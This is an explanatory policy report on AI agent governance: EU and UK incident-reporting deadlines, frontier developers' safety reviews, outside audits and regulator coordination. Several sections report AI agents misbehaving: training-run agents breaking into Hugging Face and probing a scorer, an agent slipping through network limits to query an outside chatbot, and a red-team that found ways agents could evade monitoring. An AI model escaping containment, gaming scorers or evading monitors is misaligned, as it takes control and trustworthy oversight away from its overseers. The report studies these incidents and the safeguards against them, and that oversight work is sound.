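The duties are much stricter for a bank. In an invented example, a Dutch bank uses an agent to answer customers' questions and schedule their payments. A software company supplies the agent and helps run it, using a model from an American developer. One night, a faulty update causes the agent to email account statements to the wrong customers. The agent also submits thousands of payments twice, which disrupts the bank's payment system for six hours.

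The bank's engineers discover both problems at 9:00 on Monday and revoke the agent's access. They tell the software company at 11:00. At 13:00, the bank classifies the incident as "major" under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology failures in finance. Hours of disrupted payments and a loss of confidential data would normally be enough to justify that classification.

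The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the exposed statements. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers many important services, but banks report under DORA instead because it is the more specialised law. The software company may still have to report under NIS2 if it is large enough and counts as a provider of managed IT services.

| Deadline | Who tells whom | Law | Does it apply here? |
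|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:00 | Bank tells its financial supervisor | DORA, first notice: four hours after classification | Yes; in force since January 2025 |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Software company tells the national cybersecurity authority | NIS2, early warning: 24 hours | Only if NIS2 covers the company; national laws were due by October 2024, and some were late |
| Thursday 9:00 | Bank tells the data protection authority | GDPR: 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes; in force since May 2018 |
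| Thursday 11:00 | Software company sends a fuller notice | NIS2: 72 hours | As for the early warning |
| Thursday 17:00 | Bank sends its supervisor an intermediate report | DORA: 72 hours after the first notice | Yes |
| Without undue delay | Bank tells affected customers | GDPR, if the risk to them is high; DORA, if their financial interests are affected | Probably under both |
| Without undue delay | Model developer tells the AI Office | AI Act, Article 55 | Only for a model with systemic risk and a "serious incident"; in force since August 2025 |
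| 15 days | Model developer tells California's emergency office | SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody; in force since January 2026 |
| 15 days in most cases | Provider of a high-risk AI system tells a national authority | AI Act, Article 73 | No, because this agent is probably not high-risk |
| About a month later | Bank and software company send final reports | DORA and NIS2 | Yes for the bank; possibly for the company |

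The table shows the case where the bank sends its first DORA notice at the last permitted moment. An earlier notice would make the intermediate report due earlier too. Delaying the classification would gain the bank little time, because the first notice is normally due within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

Article 73 could apply to a bank's other agents, such as one that decides whether people are creditworthy, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. A&O Shearman, a law firm, notes that the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 reports in September 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then amended the Act in July 2026, and the main rules for such uses now start in December 2027. Even then, a bank that already reports incidents under an equivalent EU law would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

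Article 55 is harder to apply to this case because the fault was in an update to the agent, and the developer may not know that anything happened. A "serious incident" can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so exposing thousands of people's bank statements might qualify. The law sets no fixed deadline, but the voluntary code of practice for these developers sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The bank's contract should therefore specify who will tell the developer, and how soon.

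Internal delays use up the time allowed for reporting. The GDPR period starts once the bank is reasonably certain that someone's personal data has been compromised. If engineers knew that on Monday morning but told the data protection officer on Wednesday morning, the officer would have only 24 hours left. A delay of several weeks, like OpenAI's, would put the bank well past the deadline.

The reports also need facts from different departments. Engineers know when the agent started to fail and how they stopped it. Operations staff know how many payments went wrong, and privacy staff can work out whose data the agent exposed and how that might affect them. Somebody also has to decide which payments to correct first, and the smallest may be the most urgent, as with the invoice agent's contractors. The bank can base all its reports on one shared record, which makes it less likely that two regulators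 receive different figures.

### Proposals to join up the reports

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. A company would submit information once, and the system would send it to the authorities entitled to it under GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws that cover digital identity and critical services. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people.

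For the Dutch bank, the GDPR deadline would move from Thursday to Friday morning, and its staff would use one portal. The first DORA notice would still be due on Monday at 17:00. The single entry point wouldn't cover the AI Act, so a model developer would have to report to the AI Office separately. This would reduce paperwork but wouldn't connect the bank's account of the incident with the developer's.

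The entry point is in a proposal separate from the AI amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. Companies can't use it yet. If the proposal becomes law, ENISA would have about 18 months to build the entry point after the law takes effect. DORA already requires similar sharing on a smaller scale. The financial supervisor that receives a bank's report must pass details to other authorities, including the European Central Bank where relevant.

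The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would update the rules for essential services such as energy, transport and health. It would also extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Both would go to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre at the same time.

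The bill regulates services, whatever software they use. It would cover an agent that manages a hospital's network, but probably not a shop's refund agent. A UK bank would continue to report to its financial regulators, while a company that runs the bank's IT systems could be covered by the bill. Selling access to a model is different from managing a customer's systems, so a model developer might fall outside the bill unless a regulator designated it as a critical supplier.

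The bill would also cover incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't. This is useful for overseeing agents, because an agent may gain access it shouldn't have days or weeks before it does any damage. OpenAI's staff found such a compromise on July 5, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A company covered by the bill might have to report a similar discovery within a day. But a regulator could receive many reports about agents that briefly exceeded their permissions and did no harm, so it would need to set a threshold for reporting.

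### Speed, legal exposure and leaks

The Hugging Face case shows how sharing information faster can help. Neither company had the whole story, but they connected their investigations on the day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. An earlier exchange might have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI later discovered that agents in unrelated training runs had used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May. If it had investigated fully then, it could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. But one case can't show how often an early warning would prevent an intrusion, and companies would also send many warnings that turned out to be unimportant.

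Early reports are often wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's first announcement described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later the company clarified that it had never planned to release that model. The announcement also emphasised that the agents wanted to steal test answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted information about the scorer. Such mistakes are understandable on the second day of an investigation, but a lawyer might reasonably worry about how they would look in court.

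Reporting an incident also risks prompting an investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A mandatory rule reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to report too. Legal limits on how authorities can use a report also help. In Germany, for example, authorities need a company's consent to use its GDPR breach notice against it in proceedings for a fine. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form for Article 55 reports states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker because it doesn't stop the Commission from investigating what it learns.

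Lawyers can also slow information sharing within a company. In the United States, companies often have lawyers hire outside investigators, partly because this may keep some findings confidential in a later lawsuit. OpenAI's outside experts were hired this way, but the company still published a detailed technical report within six weeks. Other companies may be less willing to publish, particularly if customers have lost money.

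Leaks of technical details are a more serious concern. A report may describe a flaw that thousands of other companies haven't fixed, and a portal that collects such reports from across Europe would attract spies and criminals. California exempts SB 53 reports from public records requests. Before officials pass the reports on, they must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. But if a report is kept confidential, the companies that need a warning may never see it.

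Companies can avoid much of this conflict by separating the first notice from the full explanation. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where detailed reporting would interfere with the response, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over. The first notice could give the time of discovery, the systems affected, whether the agent is still active and whom to contact. It wouldn't need to give a cause or describe how to exploit a flaw. Lawyers could approve the form in advance, so the engineer or privacy officer on duty could send it without waiting. The company would tell the software's maker about any flaw immediately and publish the details after a fix is available. This would keep early guesses out of the record and give the people in danger time to protect themselves, though it wouldn't remove the legal risk.

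## How do frontier AI developers review their own agents, and who checks them?

At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, a small group of senior staff reviews each model and executives usually make the final decision. These reviews used to focus on public releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly ran on a model OpenAI had never released, and OpenAI has since tightened its reviews of training and of use by its own staff. Outside evaluators have tested some of this work, but the companies still choose which evaluators get access and what they see.

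A frontier developer has to run a new model to find out what it can do, so some of the danger comes before the developer decides whether to release it. The refund shop, by contrast, could leave an agent it had doubts about switched off until the shop's board approved it.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

Most frontier developers organise their reviews around capability thresholds, which define the dangerous abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

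OpenAI's main review body is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 policy on severe risks, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. This resembles the arrangement that suited the refund shop, in which an advisory board advises an executive and directors oversee the executive's decisions.

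In 2024, Peters reported in The Verge that executives would brief the directors' committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Its four members at the time were a machine-learning professor, a technology executive, a former head of the National Security Agency and a lawyer. Their mix of skills is unusually good for overseeing agents, but the committee depends on managers for much of its information.

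OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Before releasing a model, staff test it and compare the results with risk tiers. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI adds safeguards or doesn't release the model. Otherwise, it records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong, drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts.

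The framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It focuses on severe harm, with thresholds for deaths and damage close to those in California's SB 53. An invoice agent that always paid small contractors last would fall far below these thresholds. OpenAI may check for unfairness elsewhere, but its most formal review isn't an ethics review in the sense used here.

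Outsiders also can't easily tell how many people do the work behind these documents, and a company can keep the same written process while changing who carries it out. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

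### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026, which is better evidence of its reviewers' influence than any policy document. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then checked each kind of job before allowing it to restart.

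On August 7, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the critical rating, which the company had never given to a model before. Given suitable tools and access, a model with this rating can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, largely on its own.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until they met new security requirements. Safety research was among the first work to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI said the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

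The pause was broadly in line with the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say who ordered the pause. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or executives may have acted first and consulted the group later. Knowing which happened would help in judging whether the review structure works.

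The second pause began on September 20. An agent working on a search task during training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of OpenAI's safeguards, that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

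OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. Detection had improved greatly since the July intrusion, which took weeks to understand, and the slow step was now stopping the agent after a person had seen the alert.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model job in the company's research infrastructure. Model output ends within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system works on the computers that run the models, so it can stop a job even if the researcher didn't write a stop function into their program. Output also halts if Control Room itself breaks down.

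The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so the system can't help with an alert that staff dismiss, as they did in June. To guard against such dismissals, OpenAI relies on its 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. Monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams together. Legal and policy staff aren't paged, which is sensible for a 30-minute decision, but somebody has to tell them soon afterwards in case a reporting deadline has started.

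Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the agents' work itself. A developer under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to monitor less, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

### From research to staff use to release

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* put these changes into a single process with three stages: research, use by staff, and release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review covering both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the directors' committee oversees them.

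During research, OpenAI assumes that a model may behave badly. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection, behind three barriers: a restricted environment for each task, a virtual machine that separates the task from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security staff.

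The controls are strictest at this stage partly because the models haven't finished their safety training. Research can also involve more agents than any product. OpenAI gives the example of setting 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, where nobody could read what each agent did.

The move to staff use is a large step because the model leaves its closed environment and can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its employees' Slack messages. Reviewers first test whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. They also test how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes in its reasoning that it will cheat is safer to supervise than one that cheats without leaving a trace. Employees who use Codex, the company's coding agent, must normally run it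 with a tool that sends risky actions to them for approval.

Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews the alerts from staff use. The refund shop could copy this by having employees use its agent for a few weeks, to see how it behaves with real messages before it can refuse a customer's claim.

At each stage, the review could be based on a safety case, the structured argument that Khan and colleagues recommended for agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability may bring unexpected behaviour, which makes the arguments less rigorous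 than those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

A safety case written a week before the September escape would probably have claimed, wrongly, that training jobs couldn't reach the internet, and cited the network restrictions as evidence. Writing the claim down would have helped only if the reviewers had also asked somebody to try to disprove it, which the teams of attacking models now do.

OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, even a harmless one, and its disclosure rules let any employee propose publishing an incident. If staff disagree about publication, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. The group therefore helps decide what the public learns about failures in a system it also reviews.

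### Anthropic's retreat from pausing alone

Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if the model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment that it would pause even if competitors carried on.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it asks outside experts to review some of these reports.

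A company has some reason to drop a promise it no longer expects to keep, because other people may rely on it. But a commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company will be inclined to reinterpret a looser rule. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

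OpenAI later paused important work twice in two months while its competitors continued, which is some evidence against the idea that a developer can't stop unless its competitors do too. However, these were short pauses to repair faults it had already found. We can infer little from them about what a company would do if the repair took a year, or if nobody knew how to make it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have made the main decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The directors approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of the board. This arrangement protects against commercial pressure better than an ordinary board does. It did not prevent the February change, though the directors and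 trustees may have agreed with the argument for it.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* require a response plan when tests show a model approaching a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. Company councils review the plan. Once a model reaches that level, a governance body must judge its safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025, the company extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

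One of these bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council, also checks projects against Google's AI principles, which cover social benefit as well as security. It works with an AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from future systems. Of the three developers, Google DeepMind most visibly includes something like an ethics review alongside its technical one. The framework doesn't show how often the councils refuse a project, so it isn't evidence that the ethics review leads to fairer agents.

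| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reviewers | Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several functions | Responsible Scaling Officer, with advice from inside and outside the company | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council |
| When they review | Training, before staff use, and before release | When a model may need stronger safeguards, and in regular risk reports | When a model nears a threshold, before release, and before some large internal uses |
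| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company governance councils |
| Who can halt work | Teams on call can pause a job; directors can delay a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A council can block release by rejecting the safety case |
| Role of the directors | Receive briefings on safety tests before major releases | Approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust | The framework relies on councils below the board of Alphabet, Google's parent |

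All of these reviewers work for the company or advise it. OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council in December 2025 to bring experienced security practitioners into close contact with its staff, but described it as an advisory group. Anyone in the table who published a finding against the wishes of the company's leaders would risk their position.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to test

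The deepest outside check so far took place at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read the company's code, internal documents and the monitoring system's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

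They found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring, and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The full results went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff in a 61-page private report.

OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which before the summer hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. By August 18, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it was monitoring all use of frontier models in research and by staff.

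Not all of this can be credited to the outside testers. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on July 21, the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and some of the changes were already under way while they worked. The intrusion alone gave OpenAI a strong reason to make them. The exercise more clearly shows that two outsiders with good access can, within three weeks, find faults that a large company's own staff had missed or not yet repaired.

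The separate investigation of the intrusion had narrower access. OpenAI planned for Wijk and colleagues to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because the data was insufficient. They had six days in total and published much more about what they found. In both cases, OpenAI granted the access and set its limits. That was generous by industry standards, but evaluators who hope to be invited again have a reason to be careful about how they criticise the company.

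### The White House Accord

The US government has asked for outside checks at several companies at once through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord concerns present-day AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI.

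On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Rein and Kaufman searched for weaknesses, which can begin without a set of standards. An audit normally compares a company with a standard, but these companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. An auditor could spend January learning how the company works, but the contract signed in December may already fix the fee, the length of the job and the documents the auditor can see. If the January standards require more, the company and the auditor would then have to renegotiate.

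The accord also leaves open what happens if a company misses a deadline or its auditor reports a serious failure, since the commitments are voluntary, though public pressure would have some effect. OpenAI itself called for firmer arrangements in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), with consistent rules on developers' accountability and stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments.

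### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors rely on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

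The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A developer has good reason to control information about its safeguards, because a description of a monitoring flaw could help an attacker. A company could also enforce an ordinary confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrassed it. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what they had permission to share, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff, none of which is public.

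The effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. A researcher who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may say nothing to an evaluator. A company could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing beforehand which staff may speak to the evaluator, on which subjects, and through which secure channel. It could then punish a real leak without making other staff nervous about answering questions.

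### Who should pay, choose and dismiss an auditor?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next year if the auditor is too strict. The problem is worse under the accord because it covers only six companies. An audit firm that worked for all six at equal fees would lose a sixth of this income if one of them replaced it for being too strict, and its other clients might take note.

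Good evidence that this matters comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

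The result doesn't transfer perfectly to AI agents, because experts can honestly disagree about whether an agent is safe enough, while a pollution reading has a right answer that another inspector can check in an afternoon. The experiment also changed several things together, so the effects of the central fund and the rechecks can't be separated. The evidence is still far stronger than that for most proposals on overseeing AI, and the accord could include a similar arrangement in which the companies pay into a common fund.

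The main objection to assigning auditors is that few people are qualified. Testing whether an agent can evade monitoring requires skills that most accounting firms don't have. Many of the people who have them have worked for a frontier developer, hope to, or hold strong views about AI risk. A company may also reasonably worry about giving its code to an auditor it didn't choose, who might be working for a competitor too. Letting companies choose from an approved list would partly address this concern, as would barring auditors from working for a rival for a year or two afterwards.

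Evaluators can also refuse the companies' money, as Wijk and colleagues did for their investigation. They then need donors, who have their own opinions, and without a contract they depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Government funding avoids both problems but may expose auditors to political pressure, particularly when the government wants its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

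Financial auditing offers a compromise in which the company still pays for its own audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, US law made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring, paying and supervising auditors at listed companies. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on the directors' role for AI audits without much change to its structure.

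A company's power to dismiss its auditor may matter more than its power to choose one, because it can dismiss the auditor after learning what the auditor has found. Listed companies in the United States must announce an auditor's departure within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the auditor then states publicly whether that description is accurate. A frontier developer could accept the same rule for its safety auditor. It could still end the contract over a leak or poor work, but the auditor could respond publicly.

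## How can several regulators oversee one agent?

Several regulators can oversee one agent if they share what they know, agree who will handle each problem, and keep their own powers to act. They also need to see the product early. Before Meta launched its Muse agent in the United Kingdom on November 24, 2026, it changed its terms after talks with the consumer regulator. But Meta turned down the financial regulator's request for joint testing of Muse, and the UK regulators' coordination forum had no power to require it.

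### Why regulators overlap

Regulators share jurisdiction because legislatures tend to create them one problem at a time. In an example from the law firm Ashurst, a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service could concern the UK's financial, data protection, communications and consumer regulators at once.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) describe overlapping authority among agencies as a common and persistent feature of US government. They argue that making agencies coordinate is often more realistic than merging them.

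Two regulators with shared jurisdiction may ask a company for the same facts in different formats, which is a nuisance, but conflicting demands are a bigger problem. A competition regulator might want supermarkets to give every company's agent access to their customers' accounts, so that Meta doesn't gain an unfair advantage from its partnerships, while a data protection regulator might prefer fewer companies to have that access. Like departments in a company, regulators can also leave a danger unaddressed because each assumes another is dealing with it.

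### Four ways to coordinate

Freeman and Rossi sort the tools for managing shared jurisdiction into four groups. The table applies their groups to the UK.

| Tool | UK example | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | The competition regulator must consult several others before using its digital-markets powers in ways likely to hamper their work | Delay | The question comes too late for the answer to matter |
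| Agreement between agencies | The data protection regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre agreed in 2023 how to share information | Staff time to keep it current | Courts rarely enforce it, and staff forget it |
| Joint rules or guidance | Two regulators' shared advice to people who use agents | Long negotiations | The text becomes vague so that everyone can accept it |
| Direction from the centre | Ministers' request to 19 regulators for AI plans | Less independence for regulators | Ministers lose interest or have other priorities |

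Duties to consult vary in strength. A weak duty only requires a regulator to ask for another's opinion. A stronger one also requires it to explain publicly any decision to reject the advice. The strongest prevents it from acting without the other's consent, which amounts to a veto and lets the more cautious regulator decide the outcome.

Joint rules are most useful when two agencies regulate nearly the same thing. In 2010, the US environmental and road-safety agencies issued joint standards for cars. The environmental agency had authority over greenhouse gases and the road-safety agency over fuel economy, but a petrol car's greenhouse gas emissions depend mostly on how much fuel it burns. Separate rules could have forced manufacturers to meet two slightly different targets.

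Such rules can take years to write, though. Five US financial regulators took more than three years to finish the Volcker rule, a limit on banks' trading with their own money that Congress ordered in 2010. A developer might replace an agent's underlying model several times in that period. Joint guidance therefore looks more practical for agents, since regulators can revise it more easily.

Ministers can at least direct regulators' attention to a subject. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the UK's science and business departments asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. This request leaves open what happens if two of the plans conflict.

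Freeman and Rossi rely on legal analysis and examples, mostly from the United States, and don't measure which tool works best.

### The UK's joint forum

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection; and Ofcom, which regulates communications. The CMA, ICO and Ofcom founded the forum in 2020, and the FCA became a full member in 2021. In the *Secretary of State letter to DRCF* (2023), the government asked whether the forum could also help regulators outside its membership cooperate on AI.

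The forum's work on agents began with research. It asked companies and others for their views in autumn 2025 and published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. The regulators presented this paper as a basis for debate, but in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin advised clients to treat it as a clear indication of where the regulators see risks.

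Companies that responded to an earlier DRCF pilot on AI preferred that regulators apply existing law rather than wait for a new law on agents, according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*. They also wanted to know how the regulators would coordinate.

On October 30, 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It explained how existing law applies to personal agents, what each regulator was already doing, and how they would work together as more people use these products. It did not create new rules.

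On November 16, the DRCF (2026) followed up with a letter to the chancellor and the ministers responsible for digital policy, business and AI. The regulators described their joint work and what they expected of companies. They also complained that although some firms had come to them early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes this passage and takes it as a warning to all the large technology companies.

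A company might wait because its plans could leak, or because early talks might lead to demands for changes before it has decided what to sell. The complaint is still fair, because a company that has told one regulator about a product could tell the other three with almost no extra effort.

### The launch of Muse

Meta told the FCA about its UK plans only in October, which left the regulator between three and eight weeks before the launch. *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish account of reporting by Wired, describes how Meta then declined the FCA's proposal to test Muse in the regulator's own testing environment. The FCA wanted to see how Muse behaves with ordinary consumers, some of whom might not understand the consequences of their instructions, and to study the risks when an agent makes purchases by itself.

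Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare. Even if Meta had agreed, the FCA might not have finished in time. Meta said its discussions with the regulators had been constructive and that it would continue to cooperate.

| Regulator | What it examined | Known result by launch |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Meta's terms and how it presents Muse to consumers | Meta revised its terms |
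| ICO | Whether people can understand and control how Muse uses their data | Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme |
| FCA | Payments, and which financial services need a licence | No joint test; Muse launched without access to bank data |
| Ofcom | Joint preparations for agents, as a member of the forum | No known change to Muse |

The most visible change was to Meta's terms. The CMA (2026) said it had talked to Meta for several weeks and that the revised terms were fairer to consumers. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA did not say which clauses had changed or formally approve Muse.

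According to Stenlund, the terms for British consumers now require Meta to provide the service with reasonable care and skill. They also make clear that answers can be wrong and that Muse may not carry out a task as the user intended. UK law already treats contracts for services as including a promise of reasonable care, so this clause may only tell customers about a right they already had. That is still useful, because people who believe the terms leave them no claim are unlikely to make one.

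The CMA expects the seller of an agent to explain the agent's limits when people sign up, and to give them the right information when they decide how much access or independence to allow. It also expects the contract to match both the advertising and the way the agent works, and not to surprise customers about who is responsible for a mistake. For example, if Meta advertised Muse as able to handle a family's shopping, it couldn't safely rely on a clause that few customers read to deal with the risk of wrong orders.

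The ICO concentrated on personal data. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says it told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes people whose emails the agent reads. Under the voluntary scheme, the ICO will be able to examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. This may give it better information than occasional complaints would, although a company can leave a voluntary scheme.

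On launch day, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies whose agents deal with money. The important distinction is between giving information and acting. A company whose agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't avoid this question by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need a licence. A product that didn't need a licence at first may also need one after an update adds new abilities.

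The FCA also has expectations of businesses that deal with a customer's agent. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a bank contacted by a customer's agent should be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from the agent at all. It remains responsible for its own agents when another company supplies them.

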